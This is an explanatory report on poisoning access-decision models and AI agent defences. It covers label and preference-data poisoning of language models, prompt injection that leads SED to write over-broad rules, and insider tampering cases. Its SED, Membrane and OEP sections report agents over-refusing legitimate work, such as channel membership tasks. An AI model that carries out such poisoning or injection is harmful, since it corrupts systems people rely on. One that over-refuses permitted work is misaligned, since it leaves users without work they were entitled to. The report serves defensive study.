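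The researchers noted that a spammer could gain by making a filter useless, because the victim would switch it off. An access model that refused too many requests could have a similar effect if exasperated managers responded by granting broad permanent permissions. Still, blocking access is probably the hardest aim to hide, because people complain when they cannot work.

### Eleven labels

Suppose the invented company's model applies the month's most common label to each group of requests. This month, honest administrators refused all ten genuine requests from contractors to export the customer database. A dishonest administrator has an accomplice submit eleven more such requests, steers them into his own queue and approves them all. Approvals now outnumber refusals 11 to 10, so from next month the model grants contractors the right to export the database.

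| Way of measuring the attack | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False labels among the month's labels | 11 of about 2,000 | 0.55% |
| New errors among next month's decisions | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Improper requests that the attack lets through | 10 of 300 | 3.3% |
| Contractors' export requests wrongly granted | 10 of 10 | 100% |

A company that tracked overall accuracy would see it fall from, say, 99.0% to 98.9%, well within normal monthly variation. Only the last measure shows the attack clearly, and the company must already suspect this group to calculate it.

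The size of the whole training set does not affect the result. Eleven approvals outnumber ten refusals whether the company collects 2,000 labels a month or 200,000, because the other labels concern other requests. The administrator would need fewer labels if he could take over genuine cases instead of adding new ones. Taking over six of the ten contractor requests would give him a majority of 6 to 4, since each one adds an approval and removes a refusal. A rare trigger may need only one label, because a group that nobody else has labelled contains no honest refusals to outnumber.

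However, this calculation depends heavily on the learner being simple. Suppose the model treats the share of approvals as its confidence. Eleven approvals out of 21 labels is 52%, close to maximum uncertainty, so the company's escalation rule would send the next contractor's request to a human. To reach 90% confidence, the administrator would need 90 false approvals against the ten refusals. Those would still be only a little over 4% of the month's labels, but contractors' export requests would jump from ten a month to 100, and somebody might well ask why. If the model keeps six months of labels, he has 60 refusals to outvote. If it counts each refusal five times, he needs 51 approvals to outvote this month's ten.

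The outcome is harder to predict with a neural network, because it keeps no separate count for each group. Refusals of similar requests, such as contractors asking for the payroll database, might counteract the false approvals. Or the false approvals might lead the network to approve those similar requests too, which would increase the damage but also make it easier to notice.

Caps on each person's influence weaken the attack most in this example. If the model counts each administrator at most once per group, the dishonest administrator's eleven approvals count as one. Ten genuine requests assigned at random reach about eight different administrators, so he is outvoted roughly 8 to 1. Random assignment alone would also stop him, because if the software assigned all 21 requests at random among the 20 administrators, the chance that he would receive eleven or more would be about one in a billion.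 However, caps also reduce the influence of the one administrator who really understands a specialised system.

### Poisoning a little at a time

A patient attacker can avoid sudden changes if the system keeps retraining on recent data. Suppose a detector compares each person's monthly downloads with the previous month's and raises an alarm when they rise by more than 20%. An employee who increases his downloads by 15% a month never sets off the alarm, yet his downloads double in five months and grow more than fivefold in a year.

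Researchers have long known about this weakness. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined it in a detector that watched network traffic for intrusions. Such a detector learns what normal traffic looks like from past data and treats large departures from it as possible attacks. This one used principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few patterns that account for most of the variation. An attacker who can add traffic while the detector is learning can change what it treats as normal, so that a later attack no longer stands out. The researchers tested ways of doing this and built a defence. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examined neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and retrain as they run, and argued that these are harder to mislead.

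These detectors learn from raw traffic without labels, so anyone who can produce traffic can influence them. In an access system that learns from reviewers, an administrator could slowly poison the model through generous judgement calls. The administrator might let a contractor export a few customer records in March, one sales region's records in May and the whole database in September. Each approval would look like a small step from what the model already accepted.

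Google's Elie Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one on the same traffic. A company that made only this comparison might miss a slow poisoning attack, because consecutive versions would differ so little. Comparing the new model with last year's would be more likely to reveal the attack, but would also show legitimate changes made since then.

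### False reports to Gmail

Bursztein's article also describes feedback poisoning of Gmail, whose spam filter learns from users' reports that messages are spam or not spam. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own spam messages as legitimate, hoping to shift the filter's boundary between the two. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report how much spam got through as a result, so the article is evidence that people try feedback poisoning but doesn't measure how well it works.

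Attackers have also used feedback against legitimate content. In 2017 a group of users on the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings in the Apple and Google app stores to damage its standing. Bursztein concludes that designers should expect any feedback mechanism to be abused, and that feedback should never lead to a penalty without some check that it is genuine.

The attackers in these campaigns were outsiders who made up for the tiny weight of each report by sending many of them. By contrast, one administrator out of 20 supplies 5% of the human labels. Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples each user can contribute, but he also observes that limits per account encourage attackers to buy or create more accounts. A dishonest administrator cannot easily create another administrator, so a limit per person should work better inside a company than on a public email service.

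### Experiments on preference training

Much of the recent research on feedback poisoning concerns language models, which also learn from people's verdicts. Typically, a person compares two answers and marks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the marked pairs.

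*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early attacks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues changed which answers were marked as better but left the answers unchanged, and Rando and Tramèr proposed a universal backdoor. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues added new preference pairs. In many of these attacks, the attacker had a great deal of control, often over both the question and the answer.

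Nika and colleagues then ask how many pairs an attacker must add to make a model adopt a behaviour of his choice. They assume that he knows everything about the learning system and can find a pair of answers that differ in whatever way he needs. For a simplified form of DPO, they prove that the number of added pairs is at least

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\,\xi_{\max}}\left(\lVert\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\mu}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

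In this formula, *θ<sub>μ</sub>* stands for the model's original settings and *θ*<sup>†</sup> for the settings the attacker wants, so the term between the double bars is the distance he has to move the model. The tolerance *ε′* is how close the model must get to the attacker's target, *λ* is how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, *ξ*<sub>max</sub> is a constant of about 0.28, and *n̄* is the number of honest pairs already in the data. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so a drastic change takes far more poisoned pairs than a slight one.

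The theory leaves open whether a large honest dataset protects a model against a small, well-chosen attack. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) write in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the existing dataset. But the proportional growth appears in the upper bounds, which give a number that is always enough. The lower bound subtracts *n̄*, so with enough honest data it falls below zero and sets no minimum on the number of pairs.

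Experiments give a more direct answer, although they differ in what the attacker can do. Yang and colleagues let the attacker see the whole dataset and reverse labels in it. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the same access and also lets him inspect the inside of a trained reward model. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can only type prompts and vote on the replies.

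| Experiment | What the attacker does | Poisoned share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reverses selected labels | 7 of 50, or 10 of 401 | The model moves close to a target known to be reachable |
| Shi and colleagues | Reverses selected labels | 0.5% of about 102,000 pairs | Safety score falls from 92.30 to 83.11; chat score goes from 89.39 to 89.11 |
| Hillel and colleagues, invented animal | Writes prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 examples | Model picks the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5% |
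| Hillel and colleagues, false financial news | Writes prompts and votes | 100, diluted with 10,000 honest examples | Model picks the false statement 73% of the time, up from 34% |
| Hillel and colleagues, open-ended questions | Writes prompts and votes | 5,000 of 10,000 examples | 16% of answers contain the false claim |

The result from Shi and colleagues is closest to the eleven-label example. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into interpretable features, to pick out 32 features related to safety. They then ranked the training pairs by how strongly each one taught safe behaviour, reversed the labels at the top of the list and trained a new reward model. Reversing the same number of labels at random did no harm, and the safety score rose slightly to 93.24, so the damage came from the choice of labels.

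Shi and colleagues did not use the reward model to train a language model. They also needed a complicated method to find the labels that mattered. A dishonest administrator could find the labels that matter to him more easily, because he can see from the fields on the request form which cases concern contractors and the customer database.

Yang and colleagues help to explain why well-chosen labels are so powerful. They analyse a simplified model whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features. Each label pushes the model's weights in some direction during training, and reversing the label changes that push by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker's problem is then to find a few labels whose changes add up to the shift he wants. If no single reversal has a strength above *B*, and *μ* is the greatest similarity in direction between any two of them, on a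 scale from 0 to 1, then *K* reversals have a combined strength of at most

$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

Ten reversals in completely unrelated directions can therefore be at most about 3.2 times as strong as one, while ten in the same direction can be ten times as strong. No choice of *K* labels will achieve a shift that exceeds this limit. The contractors' requests are nearly identical, so by this reasoning false labels on them would reinforce one another almost perfectly.

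The tests by Yang and colleagues are less informative than their theory. The researchers picked some labels at random, worked out the target that reversing them would produce, and checked whether their algorithms could find those labels again. This shows that the search works when a solution exists, but an attacker might have a goal that can't be achieved by reversing a small set of labels.

### An ordinary user's votes

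*LLM Hypnosis* describes an attack in which a user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the reply when it chooses the false one. The user never writes the false answer into the training data. After training on these votes, the model tends to prefer the false statement even when the question doesn't ask for a random choice. The researchers simulated the votes and trained small open models with about seven billion parameters, so the attack has not been shown to work on a commercial chatbot.

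Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share, so honest feedback diluted it surprisingly little. They suspect that the honest examples do not cancel the false ones because they concern other subjects and push the model in unrelated directions. The majority learner in the invented company behaves the same way for a simpler reason, which is that it does not count votes on other groups.

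The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the invented animal and the false news, it returned to its original answers with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. The exception was insecure programming, where the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions after training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. The training method also seems to matter. Hillel and colleagues describe the results under DPO as comparable, but they look much weaker, since the false statement about the animal reached only about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

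### From text preferences to access decisions

The attack did best on the two-option questions, which resemble an access model's task more closely than the open-ended ones do, because an access model chooses between approving and refusing. A model trained only on an access log may also be easier to mislead than a language model. The language models relied on what they had learned from vast amounts of text, whereas a small classifier learns about contractors only from the labels. These are reasons to take the experiments seriously, but the percentages can't be assumed to apply to access systems.

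Other differences favour the defender. Access decisions are governed by a written policy, so an auditor who reviews the eleven approvals can show that they were wrong. There is usually no such rule for which of two chatbot answers is better, which makes a dishonest vote hard to distinguish from an unusual taste. A chatbot user can also invent as many prompts as he likes, whereas each false access request needs a real account and a real resource, and each false approval creates a grant that other security software may detect.

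The feedback loop may make an access system more vulnerable over time. Once the model has stopped escalating contractors' requests, it gets hardly any feedback that could correct it, so an attacker may need to succeed only once. With a chatbot, the developer can keep collecting votes on a subject after the model has learned something false about it, and honest users may eventually correct the error.

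### Known cases of tampering

People with inside access have sabotaged AI systems by other means. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said that its commercial products were unaffected and that press reports had greatly exaggerated the damage. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's normal review.

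Neither case involved labels on access decisions. The intern interfered with training directly, and whoever changed Grok's instructions did not need to train it through feedback. The experiments on spam filters and language models did not take place in a company's access system either. The threat to such systems is therefore an inference from how they learn and from attacks on related systems, not from a measured frequency. Known cases would probably be a poor guide to the frequency anyway, because a contractor who wrongly receives export rights has good reason not to report it, whereas Grok's strange replies were public and its users could complain at once.

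## Over-broad rules learned from a single incident

An administrator who poisons a model through its labels usually has to outnumber honest colleagues who judge the same kind of request, but a system that keeps written rules may not consider how many reviewers agree. Some recent defences for AI agents write a new rule whenever they detect a successful attack. A single correctly identified attack can be enough to make such a defence refuse legitimate work, a problem researchers call over-refusal. Their evidence comes from software that protects AI agents, not from systems that decide employees' access requests, although the best-studied case involves adding people to a private channel, which is a way of granting access.

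### From an incident to a rule

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, present SED, a program that protects an agent without retraining the model behind it. One of the threats it addresses is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or some other text that the agent reads while working for somebody else. SED handles each task as follows:

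1. SED picks the most relevant rules from its memory and adds them to the agent's instructions as mandatory security rules.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the whole record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, it describes what went wrong and picks out the evidence.
4. A language model turns the harmful episode into at most three rules. Each has a name, a description, a scope, a list of warning signs, a list of responses and a note on the harm.
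5. SED files the new rules in a tree. It merges duplicates and can place related rules under a more general parent rule, which it also enforces.

To find relevant rules, SED converts the text of the task and of each rule into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores each rule *p* against the task *x* by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s(x,p) = \cos\left(\phi(x),\ \phi(\text{body}(p))\right)$$

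Here *φ* converts a text into numbers. The score is high when the two texts are about similar things. SED selects up to three high-scoring rules, with no more than two from the same branch of the tree, and adds their parents. It is therefore likely to select a rule about channel membership whenever somebody asks to change membership, whether or not the request is legitimate.

Le and colleagues tested SED on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share of planted instructions that achieved the attacker's goal fell from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent still completed 89.69% of ordinary tasks, as many as before. Much of SED's strength comes from generalising. Against an attacker who kept rewording harmful requests, recalling past incidents alone cut the attacker's success rate from 98% to 42%. Turning the incidents into rules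 cut it to 28%, and organising the rules in a tree cut it to 18%.

SED stores nothing from harmless episodes, so the model that writes the rules is given a harmful incident without a similar harmless one for comparison. It has to guess which features of the incident made it harmful.

### One addition to a private channel

In the preprint *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested whether an outsider could exploit that guess. In AgentDojo's imitation of the workplace chat service Slack, they hid an instruction in content that the agent would read, telling it to add an outside user to a private channel. The agent, which ran on the open model Nemotron, obeyed. SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful, and SED wrote rules to prevent a repeat.

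In that episode, the agent followed an instruction that did not come from its user and changed a channel's membership. A rule against either action would have stopped the attack, but a rule against changing membership also blocks legitimate changes. SED's rules were too broad in this way often enough to disrupt every run of the experiment.

In each of the ten runs, Noor and Jiang built SED's memory and froze it before the agent attempted five legitimate membership and invitation tasks, four unrelated tasks and six versions of the original attack. For comparison, they also ran SED with a memory that contained an ordinary injection incident instead of the membership incident. With that memory, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks. After the single membership incident, it completed 18 of 50, and every run included at least one refusal. It still completed all the unrelated tasks,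 probably because they didn't trigger retrieval of the membership rule. The original attack failed all 60 times, so a company that judged SED only by the attacks it blocked would have given it a perfect score.

Further incidents of the same kind did not broaden the rule. When SED then processed harmless tasks, success on legitimate membership tasks recovered to about 60–65%. However, the rule stayed in memory, and the agent still had trouble with a request to add several people at once.

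The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks after poisoning, compared with 36% in the first. The 95% confidence intervals, 38–65% and 24–50%, overlap, and Noor and Jiang attribute the difference to variation in the service that ran the models. The drop itself is more certain, since performance fell below the clean level in all 20 runs. The main experiments cover one defence and one kind of action. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did all the judging and rule-writing, and another model might write narrower rules.

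Noor and Jiang also changed how SED selects what to store. They report that its released code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's answer key, which no company would have, so they let SED's judge decide instead. This report is hard to reconcile with Le and colleagues' description of a judge that works without such answers. The low attack rate that Le and colleagues report on AgentDojo may therefore depend partly on access to the answer key.

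The attack works only if the agent first follows the injected instruction once. Nemotron and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each did so in seven of eight trials on Slack. The poisoning also worked on gpt-oss-120b, though less consistently. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never followed the instruction in eight trials on Slack and eight on a banking task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted all 16 attempts in banking, but the table has no Slack result for it. SED has no harmful episode to learn from when an agent resists, so this attack may stop working as agents get better at ignoring injected instructions.

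### Five attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang tried to corrupt SED more directly in five other ways, and none worked:

- They tried to get the attacker's own instructions copied into a stored rule. The rule-writing model described the attack in general terms and left the instructions out.
- They added other memories to crowd out a useful rule. SED retrieves by relevance and not by age, so the rule still ranked high.
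- They supplied related rules in the hope that SED would combine them into an unsafe one. SED kept or strengthened the protection.
- They planted false reports of harmful actions, such as fake audit logs and receipts. The judge looked at what the agent had actually done and was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They spread a harmful result over several innocent-looking steps. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

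The tests are small, so an attack that failed all ten times could still have a true success rate of up to about a quarter, and a more persistent attacker might find a better version. Still, the attacks that tried to deceive SED failed. The one that succeeded gave it a real incident, which SED judged correctly and then generalised too far, so better detection of false evidence would not have helped.

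### Rules from false alarms

The same harm can occur without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague from inside the company, summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it, and correctly updating a field in a record. Each mistake can lead to a rule that blocks similar work later. They did not measure how often this happens, but it did not affect their main comparison, in which the clean memory caused no refusals.

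Le and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they applied 14 rules that SED had learned from 11 harmful episodes to legitimate tasks in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents help with misuse. The agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the legitimate tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. In one task, the agent had to pay an investigator through a dark web site. The judge mistook such steps for harm, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. The further loss of 1.6 points is small, but these tasks contained no attacks, so any rule SED learned from them was a mistake.

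False alarms could add up in a large organisation. The invented company handles 9,700 proper requests a month. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them, it would produce about ten false incidents a month, and each could become a rule.

### Matched examples and a broadness check

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies, both of which act before SED stores a rule.

One way to avoid an over-broad rule is to give the rule-writing model a harmless example alongside the attack, such as a user asking the agent to add a colleague to a channel. The model can then infer that adding people is not what made the attack harmful.

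The other is an automatic broadness check. A language model invents eight legitimate requests for the same type of action, including adding one person, adding several, and inviting people from inside and outside the company. A fixed test checks whether the rule forbids adding people, inviting them or granting access regardless of who asked. In a second test, a model predicts whether the rule would block any of the eight requests. If the rule fails either test, the rule-writing model has up to two attempts to narrow the rule so that it still catches the original attack. If both attempts fail, SED keeps the narrowest version that catches the attack and logs the case.

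| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Nemotron runs with a failure | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 10 of 10 | 44% |
| Matched harmless example | 82% | 7 of 10 | 72% |
| Broadness check | 88% | 5 of 10 | 60% |
| No poisoning | 100% | 0 of 10 | 100% |

The original attack failed in all 60 trials under every poisoned condition, so narrowing the rules did not visibly weaken protection. Neither remedy is clearly better, because the confidence intervals overlap on Nemotron and the order reverses on gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b figures are also hard to interpret. Noor and Jiang write that they counted only two tasks for that model and ran each condition ten times, which would give 20 results, but 44% and 72% of 20 are not whole numbers.

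Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from cases that a single example does not cover. With the matched example, Nemotron completed the task of adding several people at once in only three of ten runs, but it succeeded in 38 of 40 runs on the other four tasks. The broadness check, which generates requests to add several people at once, raised success on that task to eight of ten runs. Its designers had listed the right types of request in advance, and it might do worse on a type that nobody thought of.

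Rewriting also does not always narrow a rule enough. In the ten runs with the broadness check, SED proposed 25 rules. Fifteen already depended on the source of the instruction, nine became narrow enough after rewriting, and one stayed too broad.

Noor and Jiang saw the agent refuse legitimate requests that closely resembled the attack even when the stored rule contained the correct exception. They suggest that gpt-oss-120b may have gained less from the broadness check because a precise rule helps only if the agent applies it correctly, but they did not test this. A company would therefore have to check both the rule's wording and what the agent does with the rule in force.

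### Lessons stored in pairs

*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the idea of a matched example. Its defence screens requests before a model or agent acts on them. Each lesson in the defence's memory pairs the conditions for blocking a request with a description of similar requests that should be allowed. Before a decision, a language model discards retrieved lessons that do not fit the case.

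When the researchers removed the paired learning to test the design, wrongful refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful chat requests for which they wrote harmless counterparts, and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. The share of attacks that got through also rose, from 9.1% to 12.3% on HarmBench and from 25.9% to 28.3% on AgentHarm, so the extra refusals did not improve safety. Even with pairing, wrongful refusals rose in 11 of 12 tests when Membrane kept learning from a new type of attack, in one case from 5.1% to 17.0%.

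Choi and colleagues also poisoned Membrane's memory and found it easier to make Membrane refuse too much than to make it let attacks through. In one test, presenting harmless requests as harmful at a poison rate of 20% raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. In a separate test, presenting harmful requests as harmless raised attack success only from 2.1% to 2.5%. An attacker who could write directly into the memory raised wrongful refusals to 32.1%. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought the rate back to 10.8%.

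That last measure would probably not have prevented the trouble with the private channel, because SED wrote the rule itself, through its normal process, after a real attack. If SED treated its own rules as unvetted, it would also give little weight to the good ones until someone had checked them.

Membrane needs a harmless counterpart for every harmful request. The researchers supplied these counterparts in their experiments but leave open how a working system would find them. The broadness check avoids this problem by inventing its own examples.

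### Frightening examples

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can make an agent learn over-broad rules without breaking any rules himself. The attack targets agents that solve problems and periodically summarise their experience into advice for later tasks. The attacker, an ordinary user, gives the agent ten unusual cases in which an uncommon method is right, and describes a disaster that results from not using it.

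In one example, an agent books a flight to Miami without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the traveller. In another, a blizzard traps a skier. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before booking any travel, and later does so for an indoor business meeting in Chicago. That check only adds an unnecessary step, but an agent that learned a similar rule in medicine, to prefer the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences, chose dengue fever when the answer was chikungunya.

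The table gives the share of later tasks on which the attack succeeded against agents running on GPT-4o.

| Variant | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and solutions, no disaster | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Full cases, kept as they are | 47% | 34% | 65% |
| Full cases, summarised into rules | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Summarised, after a search for broader cases | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Summarised, after a debate between several agents | 29% | 21% | 31% |

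The described disasters caused most of the harm, and summarising the cases into rules made it worse. For SED, turning incidents into rules improved protection. It can have both effects because a general rule covers variations that nobody has seen yet, some of which are legitimate. Looking for broader cases before storing a rule helped for the same reason the broadness check did, and also only partly.

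The attack had little effect when Wang and colleagues mixed in enough normal cases. SED discards normal cases before it writes any rules, which may be why one incident was enough to mislead it. The comparison is loose because the two attacks have different aims and target different systems.

### An administrator's written correction

None of these studies tested lessons written by human administrators, so what follows is inference. Suppose the invented company stores such lessons as text. After a contractor leaks the customer database, the administrator who handled the case writes "Refuse requests to export the customer database." She means requests from contractors, but the system also refuses the 40 legitimate export requests that sales employees make each month.

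A written lesson, unlike a single refusal, is not weighed against colleagues' labels unless the company arranges it. The lesson is also likely to be too broad, for the reason Wang and colleagues exploited, because people tend to write lessons after something has gone badly wrong. An insider who wanted to block a rival team's work could deliberately write the same lesson and plausibly call it caution.

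The company has some advantages over SED. It can ask the administrator what she meant, and 40 salespeople who cannot do their work will complain. It also has a log of past approvals, which can supply the harmless examples that Membrane's designers had to provide. If the system tested her sentence on last month's requests before storing it, she would see 40 approvals turn into refusals and could correct the sentence, perhaps in a preview like the one in Microsoft's alert-triage agent. The test depends on the old approvals being sound. If administrators had been approving contractors' exports without reading them, a correct new rule would look too broad.

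A lesson that grants too much would be harder to catch. "Let contractors on sales projects export customer data" might be right for one contractor and wrong for the next nine, and none of them would complain. The broadness check would miss the error because it tests only whether a rule would block legitimate requests. Finding it would require testing the rule against improper requests that should still be refused. Membrane resists harmful requests presented as harmless, but Choi and colleagues attribute this to the way their guard treats retrieved lessons, as background information that cannot override its own judgement. A system designed to follow its administrators' instructions would not have that protection.

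## Inconsistent and biased administrators

Honest administrators also mislabel some of the requests they review. The harm depends more on whether their mistakes tend in the same direction than on how many they make.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Suppose 100 requests are identical in the model's input because the request form doesn't record how they differ, and 60 of them are improper. If administrators label every request correctly, a model that adopts the most common label will refuse all 100.

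Now suppose that careless administrators get 30% of the cases wrong at random, whichever answer is right. They approve 18 of the 60 improper requests and refuse 12 of the 40 proper ones. That makes 54 refusals, so the model still refuses the group. This is label noise in its simplest form. If a share *q* of the group is improper and each label is wrong with probability *e*, the share of refusals is

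$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *e* is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2*e* is positive, so the noise moves the share of refusals from *q* toward one half without changing the majority answer.

Systematic bias can reverse what the model learns. If a share *q* of the requests in a group are improper, and administrators approve a share *b* of those but never refuse a proper request, they refuse a share *q*(1 − *b*) of the group. When *q* is 60% and *b* is 30%, they refuse 42 requests out of 100, and the model learns to approve.

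| Administrators' errors | Wrong labels | Refusals | Approvals | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 | Refuse |
| 30% of all cases, in both directions | 30 | 54 | 46 | Refuse |
| 30% of improper requests, all approved | 18 | 42 | 58 | Approve |

The biased administrators made fewer mistakes than the careless ones but did more damage to the learned rule. The majority changes when *b* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*q*). This threshold is only one in six for this group, compared with one in two for a group in which every request is improper, such as the contractors who want to export the customer database.

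More data helps against noise. In the example, noise cut the lead of refusals over approvals from 20 per hundred labels to eight, so the company would need about six times as many labels to be equally sure of the majority. Bias isn't corrected by more data, which only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Adding administrators doesn't help either if they share the same bias.

Noise also causes a problem that more data can't fix. If administrators get 20% of the contractors' requests wrong at random, the share of refusals settles at 80%. A model that needs 90% confidence to decide alone will keep escalating these requests forever. This wastes the administrators' time but doesn't give anyone improper access.

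### Rubber-stamping in the invented company

Administrators who approve requests without reading them approve every improper one, so all their errors are wrongful approvals. They are right about the proper requests only by luck. The invented company escalates 2,000 requests a month, of which 200 are improper. If its administrators approve 30% of the improper requests unread and judge everything else correctly, 60 of their 1,860 approvals are wrong.

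| Improper requests approved unread | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of all approvals | Contractors' exports approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 1,820 | 1.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 30% | 60 of 1,860 | 3.2% | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 100 of 1,900 | 5.3% | 5 of 10 |
| 60% | 120 of 1,920 | 6.3% | 6 of 10 |

In the last row, the contractors' majority label has become "approve", and the model learns to grant the export. A manager who looked only at the third column would see little cause for alarm in any row.

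The table applies the same rate of rubber-stamping to every kind of request. The rate probably varies, because people are more likely to skim a familiar form or one with a deadline. Suppose administrators still approve 60 improper requests, but six are contractors' exports and the other 54 come from the remaining 190. The share of approvals that are wrong is still 3.2%, but the majority decision on contractors' exports has changed.

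A small group's majority label can also be wrong by chance. If each of the ten contractor requests in a month has a 30% chance of careless approval, there is about a 5% chance that six or more are approved that month. Over a year, the chance of at least one such month is about 44%. If the company pools all 120 labels from the year, the chance of a wrong majority falls to almost zero. If the chance of careless approval is 60%, pooling instead raises the chance of a wrong majority from 63% in a single month to 98%.

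### How people behave in access reviews

Real access reviews suggest that rubber-stamping could reach such rates. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive. The average estimate was 22.8%. They contrast this with a real case from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. If the specialists' estimate held for that organisation, its reviewers left about 95% of the excessive permissions in place, even assuming every revocation was right.

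However, nobody established how many permissions were really excessive there. The ten specialists were personal and professional contacts of the researchers. Seven of them advise on access management or build tools for it, so they may see more disorder than is typical.

Reviewers approve too much for several ordinary reasons. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, lists the large number of decisions, managers who don't understand what a permission allows, and the risk that revoking access will stop someone from working. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer who wrongly revokes a permission is clearly to blame, while one who leaves it in place shares the blame with everyone who approved it earlier.

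Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment without most of these pressures. They recruited 102 people at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to review 160 permissions in a fictitious marketing department. A one-page description of the department's three teams contained enough information to judge every permission correctly. Half of the permissions were excessive, and revoking them would not harm any real colleague. The participants still kept 56.1% of the permissions rather than the correct 50%.

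The published averages imply that a typical participant wrongly kept about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions and wrongly revoked about nine of the 80 legitimate ones. Participants were therefore both noisy and biased, since they made errors in both directions but about twice as many towards keeping access.

At the same rates, the invented company's administrators would wrongly approve about 47 of the 200 improper requests in their queue and wrongly refuse about 200 of the 1,800 proper ones. More than half of their refusals would be mistakes, even though they lean towards approval, because there are so many more proper requests than improper ones. This is only an illustration, since people who know that most requests in their queue are proper might refuse less readily than students with an evenly divided list.

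The researchers suggest that the participants may have favoured the status quo, which in a review means letting the person keep the permission. If so, the same habit would push administrators towards refusing new requests, where the status quo is no access. A model trained on both kinds of decision would then learn from labels that lean in opposite directions.

One group of participants saw every permission already marked "reject". They revoked 77.2 on average, close to the correct 80, compared with 67.5 in a group without preselected answers. But they were not significantly more accurate than the other group, so revoking about the right number of permissions doesn't show that reviewers picked the right ones. Two participants accepted or rejected the whole list without looking, both following the preselected answer.

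A clearer screen may make reviews faster without making them much more accurate. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and designed an interface called AuthzMap, which they compared with two commercial systems in a study of 340 participants. AuthzMap was more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. A thesis on the same interface, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* (2014), reports similar results but gives the number of participants as 430. A company that measured only the time per review would have seen an improvement in most tasks but learned very little about the accuracy of its labels.

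### Why 90% agreement can be poor

A company that has no record of the correct decisions might give the same cases to two administrators and count how often they agree. This count is misleading when most requests are proper. In the invented company's queue, an administrator who approves every request without reading it would agree 90% of the time with a colleague who judges every case correctly.

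*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same approval rate but approved cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

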